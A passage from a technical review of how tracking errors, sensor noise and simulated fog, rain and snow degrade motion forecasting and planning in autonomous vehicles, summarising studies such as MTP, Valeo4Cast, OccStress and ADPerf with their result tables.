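None of the noise levels in these experiments came from measurements in rain, fog or snow. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues exaggerated faults seen in their own vehicle. Li and colleagues scaled their pedestrian noise to walking speed. Salehi and colleagues took their sensor noise from earlier work and their radio noise from satellite-positioning errors. Gadzhiev and Morochko used the range of message rates in a European radio standard. These are reasonable ways to learn what a predictor is sensitive to, but they can't show how much accuracy it loses in heavy rain.

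A realistic noise model would start from the errors of an actual detector in the relevant weather. Researchers would compare its boxes with accurate reference positions and record how the errors vary with distance and how long they last. They would also need to know which errors occur together, because spray that shifts a car's box may hide the car a moment later. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) provides a framework for describing how errors change over time, differ between zones around the vehicle, and depend on conditions such as fog density.

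A neural network can also learn the error pattern. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) trained one to imitate the mistakes of modern object detectors, because simpler error models miss some of the ways detection fails. The inputs it generated raised a planner's collision rate by up to 85 per cent. But such a model can only reproduce errors from the conditions covered by its training data. To imitate a detector in heavy snow, it needs examples of that detector's output in heavy snow and the true positions of the road users the detector misplaced or missed.

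## Experiments with the output of real detectors and trackers

Researchers can run a real detector and tracker on recorded sensor data and give the predictor the resulting tracks, instead of introducing artificial errors themselves. Human annotations of the same recording supply the true past and future, so researchers can measure how much accuracy the predictor loses when it receives the tracked past instead of the annotated one. The errors have realistic sizes and combinations, but researchers cannot change one kind of error while holding the others fixed.

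### Tracking errors and false speeds

The oncoming car at the wet junction illustrated three kinds of tracking error: misplaced boxes, missed detections and broken tracks. The detector can also put a box where there is no road user (a false object), and the tracker can attach one road user's box to another's track (a swapped identity).

Suppose two cars drive side by side at 10 metres per second, in lanes 3.5 metres apart, and a self-driving vehicle records their positions twice per second. In the latest recording, the tracker swaps the two cars' boxes. Each track then jumps 3.5 metres sideways in half a second, an apparent sideways speed of 7 metres per second. A constant-velocity forecast from the last two positions would be 42 metres off to the side after six seconds, although both cars stayed in their lanes.

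Fitting a line to the last four positions reduces the false sideways speed to 2.1 metres per second and the six-second error to about 12 metres. But half a second later, the false speed rises to 2.8 metres per second because the jump is now in the middle of the four positions. The false speed disappears only 1.5 seconds after the swap.

Scoring is also harder with real tracks, because nothing links a tracker's labels to the annotated road users. Researchers usually match each track to an annotated road user within 2 metres of it when the forecast is made. ADE and FDE then cover only the matched pairs, so a detector can get better scores on both by missing the most difficult cars. *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* (2022) proposed a combined score for detection and forecasting, now called mean forecasting average precision (mAPf). A forecast counts as correct only if the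 detected box is close to a real road user's current position and a predicted path ends close to that road user's true final position. Missed and false objects lower the score, which runs from 0 to 1.

### Keeping more than one possible track

Weng, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) made an early measurement of the harm in *MTP*. They ran a standard tracker, AB3DMOT, and a predictor on nuScenes and on KITTI, an older German driving dataset. The table gives minADE in metres for the road users whose tracks contained errors, with forecasts of one second on KITTI and six on nuScenes.

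| Dataset and error | Road users | True past | Tracker's past |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, swapped identity | 33 | 0.10 | 2.82 |
| KITTI, broken track | 330 | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| nuScenes, swapped identity | 4,160 | 0.47 | 8.35 |
| nuScenes, broken track | 3,365 | 0.62 | 14.52 |

The error grew by a factor of 9 to 28, but only for these road users, so the table does not show the average increase across all traffic. Such errors were common, however, and about 200 of them affected objects within 5 metres of the recording car in 50 minutes of nuScenes driving.

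Most trackers score how poorly each existing track matches each new box, then choose the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total score. In the two-car example, a badly placed box could give the swapped assignment a slightly lower total, and the tracker would then discard the correct one. MTP keeps up to 20 of the assignments with the lowest totals. It builds a set of tracks from each, forecasts from every set, and clusters the forecasts to reduce them to the usual number of paths.

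With 20 sets of tracks, minFDE over all road users fell from 3.82 to 2.51 metres on nuScenes and from 0.28 to 0.24 metres on KITTI. For nuScenes tracks with swapped identities, minADE fell from 8.35 to 3.92 metres, which was still eight times the error with true tracks. The extra assignments slowed the tracker on KITTI from 207 frames per second to 8. Best-of-ten scoring also favours the method, because one path from a correct track is enough for a good score even if the other nine come from wrong tracks.

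*Whose Track Is It Anyway?* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) removed the assignment step. Its predictor receives the boxes from each instant and a set of affinity matrices, which record how well each box matches the boxes at other instants. If a box matches two earlier boxes almost equally well, the predictor can use both, whereas an ordinary tracker has to choose one. The largest reductions in prediction error were 57.9 per cent overall and 88.6 per cent in cases with tracking errors.

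A more recent predictor, *HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), works without any matching information. It records which parts of the road were occupied at each past instant. Starting from a road user's current state, the network searches these records backwards in time to reconstruct where that road user came from, then uses that history in its forecast.

On Argoverse 2, hiding the identities raised QCNet's minFDE from 1.29 to 3.23 metres. Fine-tuning QCNet without identities reduced the error to 1.49 metres, and HiMAP reached 1.33. About 90 per cent of the increase in QCNet's error therefore came from the mismatch between training and use, much as with short histories. When tracking restarted, QCNet needed 1.3 to 1.4 seconds of new history to become more accurate than HiMAP. But the experiment used the dataset's clean positions with their recorded speeds and headings, so it measured the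 effect of losing identities without the false speeds that a real identity swap creates.

### Modular and end-to-end prediction compared

Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, a study led by the car-parts supplier Valeo and presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024. They gave two conventional predictors, LaPred and AgentFormer, the output of seven detection and tracking systems on nuScenes. They scored only moving vehicles and counted a forecast as correct if its best path ended within 4 metres of the vehicle's true position. The table shows some of the results for LaPred, which had been trained on clean tracks.

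| Source of the past tracks | Average position error | mAPf | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions and identities | 0 m | 0.757 | 2.32 m |
| True positions, identities from a tracker | 0 m | 0.730 | 2.51 m |
| VoxelNext (LiDAR) | 0.26 m | 0.317 | 2.91 m |
| CenterPoint (LiDAR) | 0.24 m | 0.285 | 2.82 m |
| MUTR3D (cameras) | 0.55 m | 0.198 | 3.04 m |
| UniAD (cameras) | 0.47 m | 0.180 | 3.42 m |

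With tracks from VoxelNext, mAPf fell by 58 per cent, while minFDE rose by only 26 per cent. Missed vehicles explain much of the difference, since the study's tracking scores imply that VoxelNext missed about half of the true vehicle positions. Brief gaps in detection may do less harm, since *ADPerf* (2025) found that dropping late detector frames had a limited effect on forecasts at ten frames per second.

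LaPred's forecasts got only slightly worse when a tracker's identities replaced the true ones. This is compatible with the enormous errors in MTP because the two results measure different things. An identity swap can ruin the forecast for the road user involved, but swaps were too rare in the Valeo-led study to affect the average much. Xu and colleagues counted only 79 among the vehicles they scored when they used AB3DMOT, the same tracker as in MTP. When they introduced one kind of error at a time into true tracks, misplaced boxes harmed the forecasts most.

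The study also compared the conventional predictors with two end-to-end models, ViP3D and UniAD, using the tracks that each model produced. Each predictor could return six paths here, so LaPred's scores differ from those above.

| Tracks | Predictor | mAPf | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ViP3D | LaPred | 0.113 | 3.90 m |
| From ViP3D | ViP3D | 0.034 | 5.94 m |
| From UniAD | LaPred | 0.143 | 4.21 m |
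| From UniAD | UniAD | 0.117 | 3.26 m |

LaPred clearly beat ViP3D, even though it had never trained on such tracks. It had a better mAPf than UniAD but a worse minFDE. The end-to-end models made little use of the map. Giving UniAD an empty map lowered its mAPf only from 0.117 to 0.112. LaPred depended on its map much more. Replacing the curated map with one that a network had inferred from sensor data lowered LaPred's mAPf from 0.760 to 0.302, about as much as replacing its tracks did.

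Fine-tuning LaPred on tracker output helped only slightly. With VoxelNext's tracks, mAPf rose from 0.317 to 0.339 and minFDE fell from 2.91 to 2.63 metres. The researchers attribute this partly to perception networks making fewer mistakes on the recordings they were trained on. Their mapping network, for example, scored 94.7 on its training data and 62.8 on new data. A predictor fine-tuned on output from the training recordings therefore learns from milder errors than it will encounter in use.

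### Fine-tuning on detector output

A year later, the same approach worked far better in *Valeo4Cast* (Xu, Zablocki et al., 2024), which combined a LiDAR detector, the AB3DMOT tracker and the predictor MTR. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues first trained MTR on clean tracks. They then ran the detector and tracker on the Argoverse 2 training recordings, matched each resulting track to the annotated road user with the most similar past, and trained MTR to predict that road user's true future from the faulty track. Several faulty tracks could match the same road user, so MTR was trained on several versions of that road user's past.

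Valeo4Cast won the 2024 Argoverse 2 challenge for forecasting from sensor data with an mAPf of 0.638, against 0.505 for the runner-up. The runner-up had better detection and tracking scores, so the advantage came from the forecasting stage. The table shows the results on the validation data with one part of the method left out.

| Version | mAPf | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.630 | 0.96 m |
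| No fine-tuning on tracker output | 0.433 | 3.24 m |
| No added stationary path | 0.546 | 0.94 m |
| No pretraining on 1,300 hours of clean tracks | 0.629 | 0.98 m |

Fine-tuning on tracker output cut the final error by 70 per cent, while training on 1,300 hours of clean tracks added almost no improvement. A separate problem was that MTR, like MotionCNN, had been trained mainly on moving road users. Adding a stationary path corrected for this.

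It is unclear why fine-tuning helped so much more here than it helped LaPred. The two studies used different predictors, datasets and matching rules, and the Argoverse 2 challenge includes stationary objects, which the earlier study left out. Stationary objects cannot be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning also doubled mAPf, from 0.336 to 0.675, for road users that did not move in a straight line at steady speed.

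In *PPT* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the Valeo researchers later trained a predictor without any human annotations, taking both the past and the future in each training example from automatic tracks. Within the Valeo4Cast system, a predictor trained this way reached an mAPf of 0.595 and a minFDE of 1.43 metres, against 0.367 and 4.81 metres for one trained on human-labelled tracks. In other tests, they pretrained on automatic tracks and then fine-tuned on labelled ones. Cleaning the automatic tracks beforehand made the result slightly worse, raising the average minFDE from 0.536 to 0.571 metres.

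This method could be useful for bad weather, because a fleet could collect tracks in rain without paying people to label them. But road users that the detector never finds would also be missing from the training data, and if rain consistently shifted the detected boxes, the predictor would learn the wrong future positions.

End-to-end models have also improved. *MASAR* (2026), which does not use a map, reports 20 per cent lower minADE and minFDE on nuScenes than earlier models that detect and forecast jointly. The comparison does not include a modular system fine-tuned on its own tracker's output, so it does not show whether end-to-end or modular designs handle perception errors better.

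### Passing uncertainty to the predictor

Fine-tuning teaches a predictor what errors to expect on average, but not which positions in a particular track are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) supplies that information by representing each position as a Gaussian distribution, whose mean is the estimated position and whose covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes its uncertainty.

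The tracker may have several candidate boxes for one person. Let $\mu_k$ be the position of box $k$, $\Sigma_k$ the uncertainty of that position, and $w_k$ a weight that is larger when the box matches the track better. The mean $\mu$ is the weighted average of the positions, and the total uncertainty is

$$\Sigma=\sum_k w_k\,\Sigma_k+\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top}.$$

The first term covers uncertainty about where each box belongs, and the second covers uncertainty about which box is the right one. For two equally likely boxes 3.5 metres apart, as in the two-car example, the second term alone gives a standard deviation of 1.75 metres. The mean falls halfway between the boxes, where there is no car, but the large standard deviation shows that the position is unreliable. The first term is cruder because it depends only on the size of the box and the detector's confidence, and the researchers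 describe it as a simple cue, not a calibrated estimate.

For training, they add errors that persist over time to clean tracks. Each new error $n_{t+1}$ keeps part of the previous one and adds a fresh random part $\xi_t$:

$$n_{t+1}=(1-\theta\,\Delta t)\,n_t+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_t .$$

With $\theta$ set to 0.15 and a time step $\Delta t$ of 1, each error carries over 85 per cent of the previous one. The noise scale $\sigma$ comes from the errors of a real tracker.

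Finally, a "teacher" network trained on clean tracks guides a "student" network that receives noisy ones. The student learns to match both the true future and the teacher's average forecast, but not the teacher's uncertainty, which would be too low for a noisy track. After training, the system needs only the student.

Three pedestrian predictors were tested on real tracker output from Oxford Town Centre, a surveillance video of a shopping street. The table gives their minFDE in metres for the best of 20 paths.

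| Training | MART | VISTA | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 1.32 | 1.77 | 1.46 |
| Clean tracks, with a Kalman filter in use | 1.20 | 0.82 | 1.25 |
| Tracker output | 1.13 | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Time-correlated noise | 0.89 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| Time-correlated noise and teacher | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

The full training method reduced the error by 39 to 69 per cent across the three predictors on this video and on VIRAT, another surveillance dataset. All the versions in the table received the uncertainty as input, so these gains come from the training. In a separate comparison, adding the uncertainty input also improved all three predictors.

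Time-correlated noise gave a lower minFDE than independent noise for every predictor, by 5 per cent for MART, 11 per cent for SingularTrajectory and 42 per cent for VISTA. This supports the concern that independent noise is a poor substitute for real tracking errors.

Training on tracker output did worse than training on artificial noise, though Valeo4Cast's success might suggest the opposite. The researchers warn that such training can fit a predictor too closely to one tracker's errors. The small amount of data may have worsened this overfitting, since the training tracks came from the first 80 per cent of each video and the test tracks from the rest.

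All of these tests used pedestrian video, not driving data. The surveillance cameras did not move, whereas a car's own motion adds errors to the tracks it records. The method also does not handle missing observations or identity swaps that have already happened, both of which matter in heavy rain or fog.

### The missing comparison by weather

These experiments measure how perception errors affect the forecast, but not how much rain, fog or snow increases those errors. MTP, the ICRA comparison, Valeo4Cast, PPT, HiMAP and the pedestrian study do not separate their results by weather. The abstract of *Whose Track Is It Anyway?* gives separate results for cases with tracking errors, but not for bad weather.

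nuScenes labels rainy scenes, so results on it can be split by weather. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, compared three detectors and found that their performance fell only slightly on average in rain. But the dataset counts any scene with raindrops on the windscreen as rainy, even if the rain has stopped, so this result is weak evidence about heavy rain. At night, performance fell by 36 per cent for a LiDAR detector and by 55 to 58 per cent for two camera detectors. *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) separates its results by weather, but it evaluates tracking, not prediction.

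A future comparison could also miss much of the harm if it reported only displacement errors. In the Valeo-led study, replacing CenterPoint's LiDAR tracks with MUTR3D's camera tracks lowered LaPred's mAPf by 31 per cent but raised its minFDE by only 8 per cent. Fog could make displacement errors even more misleading by hiding the distant cars that are hardest to predict. The average error for the remaining cars might then fall, even though the vehicle had no forecast for the hidden ones.

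## Experiments that add fog, rain and snow to sensor data

The tests with real detectors did not separate their results by weather. Researchers can test bad weather specifically by adding artificial fog, rain or snow to camera images and LiDAR scans from ordinary recordings. The perception software then processes the degraded data, while the original annotations still provide the true positions. How well such a test predicts performance on a wet road depends on how realistic the artificial weather is.

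### How weather affects each sensor

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. The share of light that survives a distance $d$ is $e^{-\alpha d}$, where the extinction coefficient $\alpha$ is larger in denser fog. Meteorologists define visibility $V$ as the distance over which 5 per cent of the light survives, so

$$\alpha=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{V}\approx\frac{3}{V}.$$

At a visibility of 100 metres, the attenuation coefficient is about 0.03 per metre. A LiDAR pulse travels to its target and back, so for a car 50 metres away the share of its light that survives is $e^{-2\times 0.03\times 50}=e^{-3}$, or about 5 per cent. The signal is weakened further because the reflected light spreads out on its way back and a dark car reflects little of the light that hits it.

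Fog affects a camera less at the same distance, because the light from the car crosses the fog only once. The table shows the formula's results for a visibility of 100 metres.

| Distance to the car | Light reaching the camera | LiDAR light surviving the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 55% |
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.25% |

If the LiDAR cannot detect cars beyond 50 metres, and a self-driving car and an oncoming car each travel at 10 metres per second, they are 2.5 seconds from meeting when the LiDAR first detects the oncoming car. The predictor then has only a very short track to use.

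Fog also adds light of its own. If $J$ is the brightness of an object on a clear day and $A$ the brightness of the fog, the camera records

$$I=J\,e^{-\alpha d}+A\,(1-e^{-\alpha d}).$$

Fog makes distant objects in camera images fade towards a uniform grey. In a LiDAR scan, fog droplets can reflect light straight back to the sensor and appear as solid points in empty air, mostly close to the sensor.

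Raindrops are larger and much further apart than fog droplets, so rain usually blocks less light. But drops on a lens distort part of the image, tyres throw up spray that hides the car behind it, and a wet road reflects laser pulses away from the sensor like a mirror. A single snowflake is big enough to reflect a laser pulse back to the sensor, so snow fills the scan with false points. Snow can also cover the sensor.

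Most car radars use waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet. These waves pass through fog almost unaffected and lose roughly a fifth of their power over a 100-metre round trip in heavy rain of 25 millimetres per hour, so radar is well suited to use alongside cameras.

### How researchers imitate the weather

The most realistic way to add fog to a camera image is to apply the scattering equation to every pixel, which requires an estimate of each pixel's distance. *RESBev* (2026) uses this type of model for fog, and for snow it lays random flakes over the image and lowers the contrast. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) imitates rain on a lens by adding haze, droplets and vertical smears. LiDAR simulators weaken or delete some points and add false ones.

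Many driving studies instead use image tools that computer-vision researchers built to test photo classifiers. The fog in one popular library, imagecorruptions, is a random cloud pattern that covers near and far objects alike. In real fog with 100 metres of visibility, a car 10 metres away keeps three quarters of its contrast, while one 80 metres away keeps about 9 per cent. A predictor tested with the cloud pattern may therefore still have data on distant cars that real fog would hide.

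Simulated weather can also be unrealistic in how it changes over time. Software that draws new snowflakes for every image causes errors that partly cancel over time, but a real drop on a lens can distort the same part of the view for several seconds.

The severity levels are also hard to match to real weather. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) sets its LiDAR rain to rates of 0.2, 1.6 and 7.3, and the underlying simulator's unit is millimetres per hour. Meteorologists in the United States call rain heavy above about 7.6 millimetres per hour, so even the "hard" level is moderate rain. Two different datasets are also called nuScenes-C. The one that *DIVER* (2025) uses has 27 types of corruption at five levels, while the one in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (2024) has eight types at three levels.

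Many tests corrupt one sensor and leave the others clean, though fog affects both cameras and LiDAR. *MSC-Bench* (2025) includes simultaneous faults, such as a failed camera combined with interference between LiDAR sensors. Like the experiments on damaged tracks, these methods leave out the effect of weather on how people drive.

### Small LiDAR errors

Even in good weather, a LiDAR places each point with an error of a few centimetres. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) tests whether such errors affect obstacle detection. Its tool, SORBET, shifts points in scans from the KITTI dataset by at most 2 centimetres. Another test removes 60 per cent of the points on each obstacle, to imitate a car whose paint absorbs more light. This test is the closest to bad weather, because fog and wet surfaces also reduce the number of points.

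They ran five detectors, including the one from Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's self-driving system, on 3,769 scans. The table shows how much the number of detected obstacles changed and how many boxes moved by more than 10 centimetres in some direction.

| Detector | Detections changed, 2 cm shifts | Detections changed, 60% of points removed | Boxes moved, 2 cm shifts | Boxes moved, 60% of points removed |
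|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 9.6% | 20.8% | 2.3% | 32.1% |
| PointRCNN | 17.5% | 23.5% | 14.1% | 28.1% |
| Voxel RCNN | 4.9% | 15.0% | 4.7% | 26.8% |
| TED | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 10.4% |
| Apollo | 6.5% | 20.1% | 15.6% | 28.4% |

TED, the newest of the five, was unaffected by the small shifts, so this weakness is avoidable. TED and Voxel RCNN also had an easier task, since they detect only cars, which are larger than pedestrians and cyclists. Removing just one point in 10,000 moved 12.5 per cent of Apollo's boxes by more than 10 centimetres. Pham and colleagues attribute this to a confidence threshold, where one missing point can change the result, but part of the change may be variation between runs, so Apollo's results need some caution.

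To test how such errors affect forecasts, the researchers took the changes in Apollo's boxes for obstacles within 10 metres and added them to true tracks from nuScenes. They then ran Trajectron++, a widely studied predictor, on the altered tracks with a one-second horizon. They measured how far the added errors shifted its forecast, not how far the forecast was from the true path.

Shifting every past position by the same amount moved the forecast by almost exactly that amount, but shifting only every third position did more harm. In the most sensitive 1 per cent of cases, a sideways or forward shift of 9 centimetres moved the end of the forecast by 21 centimetres along the same axis.

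Replacing one position with the previous one had a much larger effect. It moved the end of the forecast by an average of 1.2 metres along one axis and 1.1 along the other, and by 8 to 10 metres in the top 1 per cent of cases. At the sampling rate of the annotated nuScenes tracks, a repeated position puts a car 5 metres behind its true position if it is travelling at 10 metres per second. Gadzhiev and Morochko saw the same problem when they filled gaps this way.

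The researchers also tested Apollo's own predictor in a simulator, with one car driving alongside in the next lane. The results are hard to interpret because a small shift in the car's positions changed the forecast far more than a large one. Shifting the positions by 6 centimetres along one axis and 2 along the other moved the end of the forecast by almost 22 metres, while shifts of 5.9 and 3.2 metres moved it by less than 40 centimetres. Small differences in timing between simulator runs may explain this, even though the researchers repeated each test twenty times and kept only runs with matching timing.

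### Late detections

Damaged scans can also delay the detector. A self-driving system usually processes only the newest scan and discards any others that arrived during processing, so a slow detector leaves gaps in the tracks. *ADPerf* measured these delays in Apollo and in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Apollo's LiDAR detector took an average of 116 milliseconds per scan. Apollo discarded 52.7 per cent of nuScenes scans, which arrived every 50 milliseconds. Autoware took 128 milliseconds and discarded 6.8 per cent of scans in a simulator.

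The nuScenes scan rate is twice Apollo's default, which exaggerates the loss. But even at the default rate, scans arrive every 100 milliseconds, faster than the detector can process them.

The researchers then added up to 670 stray points beside road users, or copied whole road users into the scan. The stray points slowed PointPillar, a detector design that Apollo uses, by up to 6.2 milliseconds. Extra road users slowed CenterPoint, which Autoware uses, by 11.5 milliseconds. The missing scans and altered boxes together moved Trajectron++'s forecasts at the final step by up to 0.34 metres with PointPillar and 0.03 metres with CenterPoint. The effect was small because the system never lost more than two scans in a row.

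The outcome was worse in a test of the complete Autoware system, in which a simulated car had to change lanes within 60 metres. The car succeeded in the original scene. After the researchers added four vehicles to the neighbouring lane, the share of scans that took more than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8 to 23 per cent, and the car stopped and did not move again. The tracker had deleted vehicles that went undetected for over a second, then treated them as new when they reappeared. Without their history, the predictor made poor forecasts, and the car used its computing time on constant replanning.

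None of these tests simulated weather, which could either shorten or lengthen the delay. Fog that hides road users leaves the detector with less to process. Snow or spray could slow the detector by filling the scan with false points, much like the stray points in the experiment.

### Forecasts of the whole scene

The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks of synthetic weather mostly score detection, maps or the vehicle's own plan. *OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to trajectory prediction. It tests models that divide the space around the vehicle into small cubes and forecast whether each will contain, for example, a car, a pedestrian, road surface or nothing over the next three seconds.

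In the test, a perception network first turns corrupted sensor data into a grid of labelled cubes, and a forecasting network then predicts future grids from the current and past ones. The score for each class of object is the number of cubes that both the forecast and the ground truth assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The final score is the average over all classes and over horizons of one, two and three seconds, with 100 as a perfect result.

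The table gives results for I²-World, one of the five forecasters, on 4,519 nuScenes sequences. Zheng and colleagues corrupted only the latest frame, at the hardest level. For the right-hand column, they corrupted the LiDAR data but not the camera images.

| Condition | Cameras only | Cameras and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 17.3 | 21.4 |
| Fog | 14.7 | 6.5 |
| Snow | 11.9 | 19.7 |
| Wet ground | | 20.5 |

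With perfect grids as input, the same forecaster scored 39.8. Ordinary perception errors on clean images therefore lowered the score more than adding hard camera snow to those images did. LiDAR fog was the exception, cutting the score by about 70 per cent.

The forecaster relied heavily on the latest frame. With hard LiDAR fog in the earlier frames and a clear latest one, the score was 20.5, nearly as good as with no fog. Clear earlier frames did not make up for fog in the latest frame. In a wider test with ten kinds of hard corruption, damage to the latest frame cut the five forecasters' scores by 17 to 23 per cent, while the same damage to the frame 1.5 seconds earlier cut them by about 1 per cent at most. These models recover quickly when a burst of spray clears, but they make poor use of data from before it.

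SparseWorld-TC, which forecasts directly from camera images, behaved differently on nuScenes. Its score fell from 13.2 to 12.4 when only the latest images were corrupted, and to 11.0 when only the earlier ones were. A design that makes more use of history can also degrade more when that history is corrupted.

*FreeOcc* (2026) shows similar failures in pictures. With degraded input, the two-second forecasts of two earlier models, OccWorld and ViDAR, break into fragments and show false objects, while FreeOcc's forecasts keep the road and most objects recognisable. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

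All these scores combine road users with roads, buildings and plants. A model can score well by predicting that the road will not move, and its score doesn't show how accurately it predicts a particular cyclist's position. A benchmark that corrupts the sensor data and reports minFDE and missed road users separately would measure the effect of bad weather on trajectory prediction more directly.

### Combining sensors

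Having several sensors does not always protect a vehicle when one of them fails. When *OccStress* added fog to the LiDAR data but left the camera images clear, a system that combined both sensors scored 6.5, far below the 17.3 of a camera-only system. The combined system's perception network had evidently learned to depend on the LiDAR and could not ignore it when it was wrong.

The design of the network strongly affects how much fog degrades its performance. In the same heavy LiDAR fog, the perception score of SDGOcc, the network behind that result, fell from 51.6 to 12.1, while that of FusionOcc, another network that combines cameras and LiDAR, fell from 45.4 to 28.9. SDGOcc was better in clear conditions but much worse in fog, so a developer who compared the two only on clean data would have picked the wrong one for a foggy road.

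*Beyond the Camera* (2026) found a clearer benefit from combining sensors. Its model forecasts camera images, thermal images and LiDAR scans together. In fog, the error of a LiDAR-only version at two seconds was 4.85 metres larger than that of a baseline that assumes the scene will not change. Forecasting with all three sensors reduced the LiDAR-only version's error by 6.32 metres. The benefit was largest in fog. In heavy snow, none of the 13 camera sequences showed a visible scene, and the LiDAR results were too uncertain to support a conclusion. The study measures errors in forecast sensor data, so it does not show how well the model predicts individual road users.

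Sensors that measure speed directly can also improve forecasts. *4DLidarOpen* (2026) compares ordinary LiDAR with FMCW LiDAR, which measures how fast each point approaches or recedes. With the FMCW sensor, the end-to-end model SparseDrive forecast the paths of moving road users with a minADE of 1.47 metres and a minFDE of 2.58 metres. The minFDE was 10 per cent lower than with the better of two ordinary LiDARs, even though that ordinary LiDAR detected objects better. This supports the argument that errors in speed matter more to a forecast than small errors in position, but the comparison did not test bad weather.

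Radar measures speed too and works better in fog. *4DRC-OCC* (2026) combines cameras with a radar that also measures height, and shows an example where the combination detects a cyclist in poor light. This is evidence about perception, and it is still an inference that radar would improve forecasts in fog. A suitable experiment would add fog to the camera and LiDAR data, keep the radar data realistic, and compare forecast errors with and without the radar.

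### Training on corrupted sensor data

Training on damaged tracks often made predictors more robust, but there is little evidence so far that training on damaged sensor data does the same. Pham and colleagues retrained four detectors on a mixture of scans, one third original and two thirds with 2-centimetre shifts. For three of them, the change in detections shrank by 0.8 to 10.6 per cent. The fourth, TED, had no room to improve. The retraining had no consistent effect on the detectors' overall accuracy.

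Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned I²-World on a mixture of clean and corrupted grids, without success. Its score with missing regions fell by 1.05 points and its score with hollow objects by 1.26, although both types of damage were in the training data. This was one short training run on one model, so a longer run or different settings might still work.

A model trained on one kind of weather after another can also get worse at handling the earlier kinds. *End-to-end replay-based trajectory planning for autonomous vehicles under multi-weather scenarios* (Dun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replaying stored examples from other weather during training. The system plans the vehicle's own path in a simulator, so the results are not direct evidence about forecasting other road users.

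Valeo4Cast's success with fine-tuning on tracker output suggests a more promising experiment. Researchers could add synthetic fog to the training recordings, run the detector and tracker on them, and fine-tune the predictor on the resulting tracks. The predictor would then learn from the gaps and position errors that the synthetic fog causes in that system's tracks.

### End-to-end models in fog and snow

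*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested six end-to-end models, including UniAD, on corrupted nuScenes recordings. One condition added fog to the camera images and another added snow, both at the highest of five levels. A third combined motion blur with random errors in the vehicle's own position (a standard deviation of 1 metre) and heading (2 degrees).

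The scores measure the vehicle's own plan, not its forecasts of other road users. The plan error is the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took, and the collision rate is the share of plans that would have hit something in the recording. The table averages both over horizons of one, two and three seconds. It leaves out SparseDrive because the study scored that model's clean results differently.

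| Model | Clean | Fog | Snow | Position and heading noise with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m, 1.61% | 5.77 m, 5.38% | 7.69 m, 6.58% | 3.94 m, 3.08% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m, 0.29% | 1.03 m, 0.32% | 1.18 m, 0.97% | 1.68 m, 1.30% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 m, 0.07% | 0.63 m, 0.12% | 0.97 m, 0.44% | 1.14 m, 0.77% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m, 0.08% | 0.62 m, 0.12% | 1.03 m, 0.40% | 1.00 m, 0.26% |
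| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m, 0.18% | 0.64 m, 0.36% | 0.64 m, 0.53% | 0.63 m, 0.19% |

UniAD's plan error rose by about 10 per cent in fog and 26 per cent in snow, but its collision rate in snow more than tripled. CoIRL-AD's plan error grew by only a centimetre in snow, while its collision rate nearly tripled. A model can stay close to the human driver's path on nuScenes largely by continuing at its current speed, even if it detects little of the traffic. A small rise in plan error is therefore poor evidence that a model still detects other road users.

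The next table gives UniAD's results at each horizon.

| Horizon | Clean | Fog | Snow | Position and heading noise with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.44 m, 0.13% | 0.47 m, 0.17% | 0.44 m, 0.38% | 0.92 m, 0.70% |
| 2 s | 0.88 m, 0.20% | 0.96 m, 0.32% | 1.10 m, 1.13% | 1.63 m, 0.24% |
| 3 s | 1.51 m, 0.53% | 1.66 m, 0.47% | 2.00 m, 1.41% | 2.48 m, 2.96% |

Snow did not increase the plan error at one second but added half a metre at three seconds. The car's current motion nearly determines where it will be after one second, whereas the later part of the plan depends more on the camera images. Errors in the car's own position and heading made the plan worse even at one second. The collision rates are erratic, and the apparent improvement in fog at three seconds is a difference of only about four frames out of roughly 6,000 in the validation set.

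The method of adding weather can change whether fog or snow looks worse. Fang and colleagues found that SparseDrive had a collision rate of 0.12 per cent in fog and 0.49 per cent in snow. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports rates for SparseDrive of 0.36 per cent in fog and 0.30 per cent in snow on the version of nuScenes-C with 27 corruptions. GraphWorld's own model had a rate of 0.17 per cent in both. Such results can help to compare models under one set of corruptions, but they can't establish whether real fog is more dangerous than real snow.

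### Adapting a model while it drives

Fang and colleagues then evaluated test-time adaptation as a remedy. This technique updates the model during the drive, without labels or advance information about the type of corruption. Their method changes only the scale and offset values in selected normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a suitable range. In UniAD, that is about 30,000 of 132 million parameters, or 0.02 per cent.

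Two signals guide the changes. One rewards confident perception. If the model gives a detection a probability $q$, its uncertainty is

$$-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q),$$

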